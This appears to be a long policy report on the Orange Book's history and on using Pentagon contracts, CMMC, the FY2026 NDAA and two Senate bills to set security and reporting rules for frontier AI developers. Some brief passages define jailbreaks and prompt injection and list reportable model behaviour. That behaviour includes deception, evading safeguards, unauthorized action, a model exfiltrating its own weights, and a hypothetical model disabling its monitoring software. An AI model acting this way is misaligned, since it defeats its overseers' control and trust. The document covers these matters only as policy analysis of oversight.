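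Critics abroad, especially in Britain, also shared Sandhu's objection to grading features and assurance on a single scale. A simple device that lets data flow from one network to another but never back couldn't earn a high grade, even if an engineer could prove that it worked, because it would have no logins, file permissions or audit log. The systems that could earn one were much harder to verify. SCOMP's kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted software outside the kernel had about 10,000 more. Foreign observers thought this complexity was partly why formal verification was so difficult, and they wanted to let developers apply it to simple products.

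Rival schemes help explain why the Orange Book didn't last as a separate American standard, but not why high-security products were scarce. That shortage was already obvious by 1990, before discussions about an international scheme had begun. Admitting foreign vendors would have removed one grievance, but it wouldn't have made American agencies buy more A1 systems.

### What participants and historians concluded

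Lipner judges that the Orange Book's negatives outweigh its positives. He credits it with making vendors more aware of security, setting the precedent for government evaluation of commercial products, and starting a process that led to international cooperation 20 years later. But he thinks it diverted researchers and vendors into dead ends: mandatory security and its formal models, excessive documentation, and discretionary features that customers never used.

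Steve Lipner served on the Anderson panel in 1972, reviewed the Orange Book before publication and cancelled Digital's VAX security kernel. He later created Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for writing more secure software, which in a sense competes with grading finished products. His claim that the market was too small also defends his decision to cancel the kernel. But he had spent much of his career on the ideas he now calls blind alleys, which makes his criticism of them more credible.

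Schaefer, who also took part, is the clearest defender of the criteria in this debate, despite his complaints about how the Center applied them. He still thinks the seven all-or-nothing classes were right. About a generation later, he was dismayed that buyers could find essentially no commercial system in use with protection equivalent to B2 Multics. He blames the drafters for some avoidable mistakes, because they didn't ask experienced procurement officers to review the wording, treated the glossary as an afterthought, and never wrote down that some requirements mattered more than others. If they had, he thinks, vendors might have produced more A1 systems. But he doubts that going back to basics is practical, because no vendor will probably write a completely new operating system.

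A 2017 article in the government technology magazine GCN defends the technical ideas more firmly. It argues that only mandatory controls can enforce with high assurance the rules on moving information between classification levels, and it points to a long history of successful security kernels. This could well be true without contradicting Lipner, since a product can work as designed and still fail to sell.

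Bell and LaPadula, who developed the model underlying the Orange Book, may not have wanted it made compulsory. According to a message on an internet history mailing list, *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, both disclaimed responsibility for imposing their academic model as a national requirement and had meant it as a start on reasoning about models and specifications, not as the solution. The recollection is second-hand, so it's weak evidence about what either man thought.

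Some defenders would add, with some justification, that the government gave up too soon, since the C2 policy shifted official pressure away from the higher classes just as several vendors were working on them. But Lipner suggests that the Center may have changed its emphasis because so few high-security products had appeared. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that the end of the Cold War cut defense budgets and sent buyers looking for cheaper commercial products, but they also find the vicious circle in the 1980s, before those cuts. Their research received some support through the Naval Research Laboratory, where some of the model's main critics worked, but they also interviewed the model's supporters.

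Weak demand fits the record better than any other single explanation. It accounts for SCOMP's sales and the decisions by IBM and Digital, and it is consistent with the fact that C2 evaluations grew under the same slow process. Awkward controls and export restrictions were among the reasons demand was weak. The evidence is thinnest on how many agencies needed a high-security system and chose to do without one.

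### Did the Orange Book make C2 features ordinary?

The features that C2 required are now common. Lipner thinks the case for success is stronger if the aim was to get basic security controls into commercial products. He leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway, and whether the Center's specific interpretations were worth their cost.

Vendors would probably have added most of these security features without the Orange Book. IBM's customers could already buy the security packages RACF, ACF2 and Top Secret in 1982, before the Orange Book came out. Businesses with many employees on one computer needed to know who had done what, whether or not they sold anything to the Pentagon. The Orange Book's contribution is easier to see in requirements that customers hadn't asked for, such as clearing reused storage, though RACF's C1 rating shows that vendors didn't always meet even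 those.

The policy may still have led vendors to add the features some years earlier or more uniformly. This is hard to verify because there is no 1990s software industry without the Orange Book for comparison, and many of the vendors that earned a C2 rating have since disappeared. C2 is therefore decent evidence that a purchasing requirement can speed up a change the market already favors, but weak evidence that it can cause a change by itself.

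### The Common Criteria and the retreat from broad evaluation

The Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC. The participating countries signed the agreement in 1999, so vendors no longer needed separate American and European evaluations. The new scheme mostly followed the European approach and separated security features from assurance. Its users can write a protection profile, a set of requirements for a particular type of product, such as a firewall. Schaefer calls the result "swollen and confusing", because buyers may face a huge number of slightly different profiles that even experts would struggle to compare. In the early 1980s, Schell had made roughly the same argument for a short, ordered scale.

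Evaluation changed less than the criteria did. In the first few years, evaluators still demanded extensive design documents and often issued interpretations. From the late 1990s, a growing industry of researchers was finding and demonstrating security holes in commercial software. According to Lipner, their work showed that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others".

This may be the most damaging claim in the story, because it concerns whether evaluation made products more secure and not just whether anyone bought them. Lipner cites a 2008 presentation from the scheme's own international conference but gives no counts of attacks or flaws. A fair comparison would also be difficult, because vendors tend to get their most widely used products evaluated, which attackers also study most. Customers often run a newer version than the evaluated one, or connect it to things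 the evaluators had disconnected. The claim also mostly concerns ordinary commercial products, so it is very weak evidence of how an A1 system would have held up.

The officials who ran the evaluations seem to have found the evidence convincing enough. Officials in some national schemes began to question the process as early as 2005. The members concluded that examining products in detail, with all the design documents this required, brought no benefit. They turned to narrow lists of security features, each with tests to check that it works. In March 2014 the American scheme, the successor to the National Computer Security Center, stated that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only specific features.

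Such tests are faster and leave less room for argument about interpretation, but they lack much of what the Orange Book tried to provide. A test can confirm that the login screen rejects a wrong password, but it can't show that there is no other way in. The reference monitor and the formal proofs were meant to rule out other ways in.

The Common Criteria are still in use, and as an international arrangement they have lasted longer than the Orange Book did. In the mid-2010s, Lipner counted 17 countries that carried out evaluations and another nine that accepted the results. The European Union has since based its own cybersecurity certification scheme for products on them, which has applied since February 2025. However, the American branch no longer attempts the broad evaluation of operating systems for which the Pentagon set up its Center.

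### Baker's reading for AI

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, wrote about this history in 2025 for a series of Microsoft case studies on testing AI. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, he describes setting security standards and testing systems against them as still the closest thing to an answer for computer security, but "at best a partial success". He attributes the failures partly to politics and policy, and suggests that they may show how AI safety and security standards will succeed and fail.

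An overview of the series, Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, credits Baker with the idea that early design choices carry the "DNA" of their moment. Such choices are hard to scale down or undo later. The Orange Book fits this description. Its drafters wrote it for computers shared by many users, and the Center then refused to amend it. More than 30 years passed between the first edition and the American decision to stop evaluating whole operating systems. An AI standard written around today's models could go out of date much sooner, so it would need a quicker amendment process.

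## The case for setting frontier AI security rules through defense contracts

Most people who want to set AI rules through defense contracts are asking for requirements that AI companies protect their models from theft and tampering and tell the government when that protection fails, rather than for another Orange Book. In the defense policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write such security requirements and, as far as feasible, to base them on CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. Seven months later, the Pentagon suspended the outside inspections that distinguished CMMC from earlier rules.

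### Why use contracts

Congress has passed no general law on the security of frontier AI models, but the Pentagon can still set security rules for companies that want its contracts. The Vanguard USA (2026), drawing on reporting by the trade publication DefenseScoop, describes a Senate bill of September 2026 that would use the Pentagon's purchasing power this way before any broader federal regulation. Its sponsors have different worries. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, argues that foreign adversaries are trying to steal American AI as fast as the Pentagon is adopting it. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, thinks the Pentagon is about to deploy powerful AI without sensible safeguards. They would probably find it harder to agree on a law for the whole industry than on rules for defense contracts.

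Supporters also expect a company that secures its models for one buyer to secure them for everyone. This argument is most convincing for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Suppose a company keeps nine copies of its weights on commercial servers and one on a classified military network. A thief needs only one copy, so guarding the military one alone would achieve little. The company would have to protect all ten, along with the computers on which its staff develop the model, and every customer would benefit. A parts maker can run a separate production line for military bolts, but an AI company would have to train a separate model, because even a version adjusted for military use shares most of its abilities with the original.

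Other requirements would spread less easily. A company could give the Pentagon a dedicated team with security clearances, or extra test results, without offering them to anyone else. Protecting the military's copy of a model from tampering would not protect the public copies.

AI companies already have a reason to guard their weights, since a competitor with a copy could sell the same service. Basic protection therefore resembles the Orange Book's C2 features, which vendors accepted because their other customers wanted them too. The best economic argument for a requirement is that a company's own losses from a theft don't include the damage to the country if a foreign military gets the model, so the company will probably spend less on security than the government would like. The Orange Book precedent is less encouraging for the strongest protection, against foreign intelligence agencies.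 That protection would be expensive, it could slow down researchers who need access to the weights, and few commercial customers would pay for it.

The federal cybersecurity framework gives optimists a historical precedent, though a limited one. In 2024, CSET credited the framework's spread to purchasing by the federal government as a whole, and the Pentagon is only one part of that. The framework also sets broad goals and lets each firm choose how to meet them, which makes it much easier to adopt than a demanding set of controls. And CSET was writing before CMMC's requirements reached contracts, so it couldn't take account of what happened once they did.

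A contract binds only the companies that sign it. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies but left out Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, amid a dispute over limits on military use. A contract clause would not bind a company in that position, however capable its models were.

### From self-assessment to CMMC

The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors rest on a clause in the DFARS, its supplement to the federal purchasing regulation. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review* (2026) explains that clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors to provide "adequate security" for defense information on their systems. This generally means following a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. The publication has 110 controls, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends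 CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). Contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours, preserve images of the affected systems, and pass the clause on to certain subcontractors.

Contractors mostly assessed their own compliance and posted the score in a government database. This is a weak check because the company calculating the score needs a good one to win work. Some managers will interpret the controls leniently, and others will misunderstand them.

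A recent case suggests how long such problems can last. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports on a November 2026 settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two related aerospace contractors. The government alleged that they claimed payment between January 2018 and October 2024 while knowing that they didn't meet the cybersecurity requirements in their contracts. It also alleged that they submitted inaccurate assessments and, for much of that time, had no system security plans, the documents in which a company describes its protected systems and the controls on them. These are allegations that the companies settled, and a single case can't show how common the problem is. But if they are true, an outside assessor who asked for the security plans would have quickly found that there were none.

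The Pentagon developed CMMC to verify that contractors consistently apply the controls. It has three levels, and the level depends on the government information that the contractor handles:

| Level | Information | Safeguards | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information that the government provides, or the contractor generates for it, under a contract | Basic measures such as limiting access to authorized users and blocking malicious code | The contractor |
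| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings and specifications | The 110 NIST controls, on subjects such as access, monitoring and incident response | The contractor at first; an accredited private assessor for many contracts from Phase 2 |
| 3 | Certain controlled unclassified information | Additional safeguards | The Pentagon's own assessment center, from Phase 3 |

The levels are different from the phases, which are steps in the rollout. Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) lists four phases. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and concentrated on self-assessments. Private assessors were to take on a much larger role in Phase 2, exactly a year later. So in its first year, CMMC made self-assessment a formal condition of winning a contract but mostly did not yet replace it with private assessment.

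### The suspension of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 and all later milestones of its cybersecurity certification program. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that the department would keep the self-assessments but would not impose the planned requirement for third-party certification. In a memo, the department's chief information officer blamed "significant and often prohibitive burdens", especially on small businesses and firms new to defense work.

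The change went further than a delay. According to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* (2026), program managers may now require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, not a private assessor's review or the Pentagon's own Level 3 assessment. Officials must also remove either requirement from open solicitations and existing contracts. The department says it will still carry out some government-led assessments.

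The complaints about cost were serious. According to Holland & Knight, the federal Small Business Administration, which supported the suspension, said that compliance costs affected more than 100,000 small businesses and approached $600,000 for an individual firm. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports testimony to a House subcommittee on November 18 by Lyndon Lattie, the head of a five-person company called SmartCert. His company had been quoted just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems that would prevent it from passing.

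These figures probably overstate what the suspension saves, because much of the money would go to controls that the older clause already requires. A firm that had put the 110 controls in place would mainly face the assessor's fee and the work of collecting evidence. If many firms would have had to spend far more than that, their self-assessments may have been too optimistic, which is as much an argument for inspection as against it. More competition among assessors could also have lowered the fee. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, May 2026) reported only about 100 third-party assessors, while experts thought the program needed thousands.

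The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to review the program and invited comments. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that contractors sent more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that over half of them supported the pause. That is weaker support than one might expect from the companies that would have had to pay. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, said the program needed to be more dynamic and rely less on one-time assessments. Orange Book grades had the same problem, and AI companies update their products even faster.

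Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. Phase 2 was still on hold during the November hearing. Lattie told the subcommittee that the task force saw the most promise in marking controlled information more clearly, which could reduce the number of companies that face the costs. Other witnesses agreed that unclear marking was expensive, since a firm may secure a whole package of data when only a small part is sensitive. Lattie asked the Pentagon to focus the existing standard on the information that matters, not to lower it.

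### What still gives the rules force

Contracts still include the clause that predates CMMC, and contractors still face legal risk if they lie about complying with it. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly claims payment it isn't entitled to can owe up to three times the government's losses, plus penalties. The ILC case settled for $13 million over missing plans, incomplete controls and inaccurate assessments, even though the government did not identify any cyberattack or data breach.

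For AI, this means even a self-assessment requirement could have some effect, because a signed statement to the government creates a liability that a voluntary promise to the public usually doesn't. However, the ILC settlement came more than eight years after the alleged violations began. Investigators also had fairly simple things to look for. It is much easier to show that a security plan doesn't exist than that an AI company's precautions against a disloyal employee were inadequate.

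### CMMC outside the defense industry

There is little sign so far that CMMC has changed companies that don't do defense work, but it does reach some organizations that few people would call defense contractors. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) describes how EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, asked the task force for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts. Universities that handle controlled information faced the same November deadline for third-party certification as manufacturers. But they would have been required to comply, so their case shows how far defense contracts reach, not that organizations adopt the standard voluntarily.

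Some suppliers may leave the defense market rather than comply. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the House subcommittee that her firm relies on subcontractors for specialized work such as heat treatment. These shops need complete engineering drawings, because removing the sensitive parts would also remove details needed for manufacturing. She warned that shops unable to meet the cybersecurity requirements may drop out of the defense supply chain. A heat-treatment shop with plenty of civilian customers can stop taking military orders, and an AI company with millions of civilian customers could do the same.

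It is too early to say CMMC has failed this test. ISO 9001 spread partly because a certificate that one customer demanded also reassured others. A CMMC certificate might have worked the same way, but with Phase 2 suspended, few firms have much reason to pay for one. CMMC's controls come from NIST, so a civilian firm that adopts them isn't necessarily following the Pentagon.

### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

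The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. It contains three main provisions on the security and assessment of the Pentagon's AI:

| Section | What the Pentagon must produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity | June 16, 2026 (180 days after enactment) |
| 1512 | A review of its current practices, with a report to the armed services committees | August 31, 2026 |
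| 1513 | A security framework for the AI it acquires, and contract rules that apply it | None, but an update to Congress by June 16, 2026 |
| 1533 | A team to assess AI models, and an assessment framework | June 2027 for the framework |

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) is mainly about how the department runs its own AI. The policy must address threats such as stolen or altered models, jailbreaks (which get a model to ignore its safeguards) and prompt injection (in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads). It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The review must cover both approved AI and AI that staff use without permission, including models from foreign countries of concern. The section would affect suppliers only indirectly, when the department changes what it buys.

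Section 1513 is the provision that could bind AI developers. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers any AI system the department acquires and the components used to develop and deploy it, including source code, model weights, training data, development methods, and the software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. The framework must address insider threats, theft, tampering, and supply chain risks such as poisoned data. It must give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to interest the most capable attackers. At the strictest level, contractors would have to provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for purposes such as intelligence and military command.

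The Secretary of Defense must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow the framework. The requirements should be narrowly tailored to the technology and the task, as far as practicable, and he has to weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. This part of the act gives him enough discretion to demand very strong protection of model weights, though a Secretary who cared mainly about speed could probably satisfy it with much less.

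CMMC is an awkward base for such a framework because its levels depend on the government information a contractor handles. A model that a company trained with its own money for the general market would probably not count as controlled unclassified information. If officials applied today's levels to AI companies, the companies might have to protect the Pentagon's documents and questions but not the model itself. Section 1513 avoids this gap by explicitly naming model weights. But officials will have to write many requirements that aren't in CMMC, and as far as feasible they must design any additional requirements for all of the department's software, with special components for highly capable AI.

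The suspension leaves open who would check compliance. Congress told the Pentagon to extend existing frameworks, including CMMC, "to the maximum extent feasible", but section 1513 doesn't mention outside assessors. Officials could build the AI framework on self-assessment and still satisfy the act. That would bring back the weakness CMMC was meant to correct, and foreign intelligence agencies have more reason to steal this technology than most technical drawings.

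Another difficulty is that a covered entity must have a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host the AI. Suppose a developer sells its model through a cloud company, and only the cloud company has a defense contract. The cloud company is covered because it hosts the model, but the developer, which holds the original weights, may be bound only if the requirement flows down to it. The requirement would implement a statute, which helps because clauses that do so reach commercial subcontractors more easily.

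Section 1533 is broader. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), it creates a cross-functional team to develop an assessment framework for the whole department. The framework is to include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI, so section 1533 comes closer than sections 1512 and 1513 to addressing how a model behaves. Section 6601 requires the director of the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by other countries, which could supply much of the technical content for the strictest level under section 1513.

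The June 16 deadline for the policy and the update has passed, as has the August 31 deadline for the report. The act doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the update or the report, so people outside Congress may be unable to tell whether they arrived on time. The framework under section 1533 isn't due yet. Congress set no deadline for the supplier framework under section 1513, the provision that matters most to AI developers, and that is a serious omission given how long CMMC took.

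MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* describes an October 27 memo from Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. He asked an advisory board what technical, security and purchasing requirements commercial AI providers should meet on classified networks, and whether the DFARS adequately supports such purchases. The board will also consider a common security approval that several parts of the department would accept. A common approval would strengthen the case for setting rules through contracts, because one demanding approval is more likely to shape how a company works than a dozen slightly different ones.

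### Two bills on reporting by AI suppliers

Gillibrand's first bill, S. 4656, dates from June 2, 2026, and much of it would regulate the Pentagon's own use of AI. Defense One (2026) reported that uses such as lethal targeting and cyber operations would need written approval from an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and that Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. The section on suppliers would require a reporting clause in new contracts starting 30 days after enactment, and in existing contracts within 90 days.

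She and Banks introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29. DefenseScoop reported that its notification system grew out of the June bill. The two compare as follows:

| | S. 4656 (June) | S. 5601 (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that develop or provide a frontier model for the Pentagon, if the Secretary has designated the model as important to national security | Those with, or seeking, at least $100 million in AI contracts that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or that use a model from a company that did |
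| Regular reports | None | Security policies and measures, with every bid and again at least every 90 days |
| Notice within 72 hours | Theft of weights, foreign infiltration, compromised supply chains, poisoned or altered data | Anything that presents an acute national security risk |
| Slower notice | Within seven days, for serious vulnerabilities and concerning model behavior | In the regular reports, for other material security incidents |
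| Notice to Congress | Within seven days | Within seven days |

The June bill covers much more than spying. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) defines the theft of weights to include a model's own attempts to copy them out or break into the systems that hold them. The concerning behaviors it covers include deception, evading safeguards, acting without authorization, and new abilities related to chemical or biological weapons. For example, if a company found during testing that its latest model switches off the software that monitors it, and the Pentagon didn't already know about this behavior, the company would have seven days to report it, even without an outside attack. Under S. 5601, the company would clearly have to give prompt notice only if the behavior presented an acute risk to national security.

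S. 5601 is stronger on routine disclosure. Companies would have to describe how they vet staff, limit access, secure their supply chains and prevent the theft of weights. They would have to renew these disclosures every 90 days, while CMMC requires an affirmation only once a year. This partly answers Davies's complaint about assessments that describe a single moment. But the bill mostly requires companies to report their security measures and sets no minimum for them, so a company with weak protection could comply by describing it honestly. The Pentagon might then refuse to buy the company's model, or it might buy it anyway if the model was good enough.

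How officials apply the $100 million threshold could also matter. The Vanguard USA notes that four frontier developers received Pentagon contracts in 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. All four would pass the threshold if officials counted the ceiling, but perhaps not if they counted the money actually spent.

Neither bill would do much to inform the public. Reports under S. 4656 would go to the Pentagon and, in summary, to two committees of Congress, with procedures to protect trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities. This secrecy is reasonable because a published weakness helps attackers. But a hospital using the same model as the Pentagon would not learn about the incident from the report. It would benefit only if the duty to report made the AI company more careful, which is plausible but hard to verify from outside.

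### The fiscal 2027 act

Both bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which also drafts the Senate's version of the yearly defense act, and Congress often passes such proposals as part of that act. Lawmakers considered two approaches to AI suppliers for fiscal 2027. An amendment from Representative Jackson of Texas, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) and apparently meant for this act, would have the Pentagon issue guidance on insider threats within 180 days. The guidance would cover vetting, access controls and monitoring, but the amendment states that no company would have to follow it. Banks favors a mandatory approach, and in an interview described in Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he discussed language in the defense act that would require AI contractors to report potential insider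 threats.

By mid-November, Congress had returned from the midterm elections but still had to negotiate and pass the final act and resolve a serious dispute over total defense spending, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia expected the act and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". The clauses on AI suppliers may therefore have to wait for an agreement on spending. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may give Gillibrand's broader June bill a better chance.

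## Whether the Pentagon buys enough, and can evaluate fast enough

Any clauses Congress passes will bind only the AI companies that still want the Pentagon's business. Skeptics doubt that this business is worth much to these companies. They also doubt that officials could evaluate a model before its maker replaces it, or that anyone can yet reliably test for the properties a contract would require.

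### The Pentagon's share of AI revenue

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four frontier developers had ceilings of $200 million each. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September, Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion. If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million on either company's contract in one year, that would equal about 0.31 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue or 0.29 percent of OpenAI's.

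These revenue figures are uncertain, and they project a short recent period over a full year, so they exceed what a fast-growing company actually earned in the past twelve months. But even if both were twice the true amount, the Pentagon's share would be only about 0.6 percent. To provide a tenth of OpenAI's reported revenue, the Pentagon would have to spend $7 billion a year with the company, 35 times the ceiling. Anthropic's growth also suggests that a developer can do without the Pentagon, which left the company out of its May 2026 agreements, though Anthropic might have grown even faster with one.

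The government used to buy a much larger share of new technology. According to the economist John Tilton, it bought all the integrated circuits that American firms produced in 1962 and 37 percent in 1968, mostly for military and space programs. By the 1980s, when the Orange Book's higher classes failed, the military's share of chip sales was roughly a tenth or less. Even a tenth is about 30 times the share that a $200 million contract would represent today.

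Software standards from the same period also support the skeptics. *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, by the legal scholar Bryan Choi, describes how NIST tried to standardize federal agencies' programming languages. It began in 1972 with COBOL, a language for business programs, and checked whether vendors' COBOL products followed the standard. This worked well at first, and within five years more than 61 percent of federal computer installations in the US were using COBOL. NIST then restricted agencies to approved languages, expecting the government's purchasing power to standardize the industry too. But companies such as Microsoft and Apple chose more capable languages that NIST hadn't approved, and NIST dropped the restriction by the mid-1980s.

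The Pentagon had a similar experience with Ada, a programming language it developed to improve the quality of its code and then made mandatory. About fifteen years later, Ada programs made up only 2 percent of the software market. The language survived mainly in custom-built weapons systems, which had no commercial alternative. Choi concludes that in the market for mass commercial software, the government is "not big enough to move that market all on its own."

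Encryption is the best counterexample, because it shows that a fairly small customer can set a standard when other buyers want it too. In 1977 NIST published the Data Encryption Standard, an IBM algorithm for protecting sensitive unclassified information, and by the early 1990s it was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world. The government later promoted the Clipper Chip, whose design would have let officials decrypt messages with master keys. Of the 320 public comments on the proposal, 318 opposed it, and it failed despite heavy official support. NIST chose the next standard through an open competition and published it in 2001, and companies adopted it widely. Other buyers also wanted the Orange Book's C2 features.

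### Leverage beyond revenue

Supporters of using contracts to set standards can reply that revenue understates what the Pentagon offers. It can also give an AI company access to classified problems and to intelligence about who is trying to steal its models, which few other customers can do. That access probably matters a lot to some executives and engineers, though it's hard to say how much they would give up for it.

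The Pentagon's approval might also reassure other customers, such as a bank that can't evaluate an AI company's security itself. That depends on the bank knowing what the Pentagon checked, and neither Senate bill would provide that information. Military work can also hurt a developer's reputation with employees and customers who dislike it, which weakens the Pentagon's influence. Anthropic's dispute over military use of Claude suggests that at least one developer values its own limits more than a contract.

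A stronger reply is that the Pentagon influences what its other suppliers buy. S. 5601 would cover a contractor that builds on a large developer's model, even if the developer has no defense contract. An aircraft maker adding such a model to a maintenance system might then choose a developer that could supply the necessary security information. The 0.3 percent counts only direct contracts, so it probably understates the Pentagon's leverage. But the indirect business would have to be more than 30 times as large as the full contract ceiling to bring the total to a tenth of OpenAI's revenue.

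The administration has also asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, equal to 230 contracts at the 2025 ceiling. Most of that would presumably go to companies that supply chips, buildings and power, not to those that train models. But if the Pentagon owned the computers, it could require a developer to install its model on them and let officials test it without the developer watching.

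Congress may not provide the money. MeriTalk reports that the request is part of a $350 billion reconciliation package, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. House appropriators called this way of funding defense "risky and uncoordinated." Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the administration's mandatory requests into the regular defense bill, with priorities such as missile defense, autonomous systems and munitions. AI infrastructure is not among the priorities MeriTalk lists. Republicans could pass the package without Democratic votes only until the new Congress meets in January.

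### One product line or two

The Pentagon's requirements will affect the AI the public uses only if companies sell the public and the Pentagon much the same product. *Making Attestation Work for Software Security* (Dempsey, Lipner and Lewis, 2024) argues that software companies prefer to make one product for all customers, so the government can improve everyone's software by insisting on better practices. Companies usually do prefer this for ordinary software, because they would have to fix and test a second version too.

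It is less true of AI models. A developer can adapt a trained model for a particular customer with some additional training, different standing instructions or looser filters, all of which cost far less than training a new model. In 2026, OpenAI gave outside evaluators both the final version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a "railfree" version, presumably with some safeguards removed. Anthropic announced Claude Gov models for national security customers in June 2025 and said the models refuse less often when handling classified information.

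Whether a requirement spreads depends on which stage of development it applies to. Suppose the Pentagon requires a model to ask a person before deleting any file. The developer can train this behavior into the government version and leave the public version unchanged. But if the Pentagon requires tests for dangerous abilities on the original model, before any adaptation, the results are relevant to every customer. A requirement to protect the weights also spreads, because guarding only the government's copy would leave the others open to theft.

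Government-owned data centers would make separate versions easier to maintain, because the military's copy would already be running on different machines. But the developer would have to redo and retest the government version for every new public model, so a company that releases several models a year has good reason to keep the differences small. Frequent releases make evaluation harder, but in this respect they help requirements spread.

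### Evaluation time and model turnover

The slowest Orange Book evaluations took about five years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated September 22, about seven months later. A five-year evaluation would take more than eight times that long, and even a one-year evaluation would finish after the model's successor had come out. The Pentagon's framework for assessing AI models isn't due until June 2027, and officials will then need time to apply it.

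NIST has also been slow to set standards. It estimated in the 1970s that a new computing standard took an average of three years to develop internally, or five years with an outside standards group. It approved COBOL in 1972 but did not approve FORTRAN and BASIC, which also dated from the 1950s and 1960s, until 1980. Its standard for C came out in 1991, after programmers had used the language for many years. Choi argues that these delays left government programmers with older, clumsier languages and helped push agencies toward commercial software.

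An official who insisted on buying an evaluated AI model would face the same choice as buyers of A1 systems did, and the same temptation to waive the requirement. An older model is fine for some purposes. If a model sorts maintenance records reliably, the Air Force may not need its successor. But officials who think they are in a race with China are unlikely to wait a year or more for the most capable models.

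Some evaluations are faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, had access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It published its findings on June 26, 2026, though it couldn't produce a reliable headline number. Evaluators can work quickly if they accept a narrower question or a less certain answer than the Orange Book's evaluators would have.

### Certifying the developer instead of the model

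One way to avoid the delay is to certify how a company develops its models, so that a new model doesn't restart the evaluation. The best guide to how this might work is *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (Lipner 2024), which argues that software companies should follow a general government framework and work out the details for their own tools and products. They would publish these details and attest in their contracts that they follow them. The government could then audit a sample of companies, especially those whose software showed a pattern of flaws.

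An AI company's published process might specify which tests every new model must undergo and who can stop a release. An auditor could check the records of the last five models to see whether staff ran every test. The Food and Drug Administration has proposed a related approach for medical software. A manufacturer would get approval for a plan of future changes and wouldn't need a new review for each change within the plan.

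The drawback is that the Pentagon learns much less from the certificate about the model it is buying. A company could run every test it promised and still miss the problem. Lipner thinks it is fairly simple to check that a vendor followed its process but much harder to judge whether the process is any good. Qualified evaluators are scarce, as they were for the Orange Book. The government abandoned a 2004 attempt to evaluate development processes for this reason. He thinks outside certification has worked well only for specific, well-defined features such as encryption.

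Attestation also depends on someone checking it. Dempsey and colleagues report that since 2016 every Pentagon contractor, except for suppliers of commercial off-the-shelf items, has attested to applying NIST's 110 security controls. Every inquiry by the department's inspector general found contractors that had attested without complying. Inspectors may have chosen suspicious cases, so these findings don't show how common the problem was, but they are consistent with the later allegations against ILC Dover.

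The government tried a broader version of Lipner's approach but timed it poorly. From June 2024, companies that sold critical software to federal agencies had to attest that they followed certain secure development practices, and from September the rule applied to other software too. The form required some practices only "to the extent feasible." Companies that couldn't comply could submit a compliance plan, with no deadline for carrying it out. In one survey of security professionals, only 20 percent of companies were ready.

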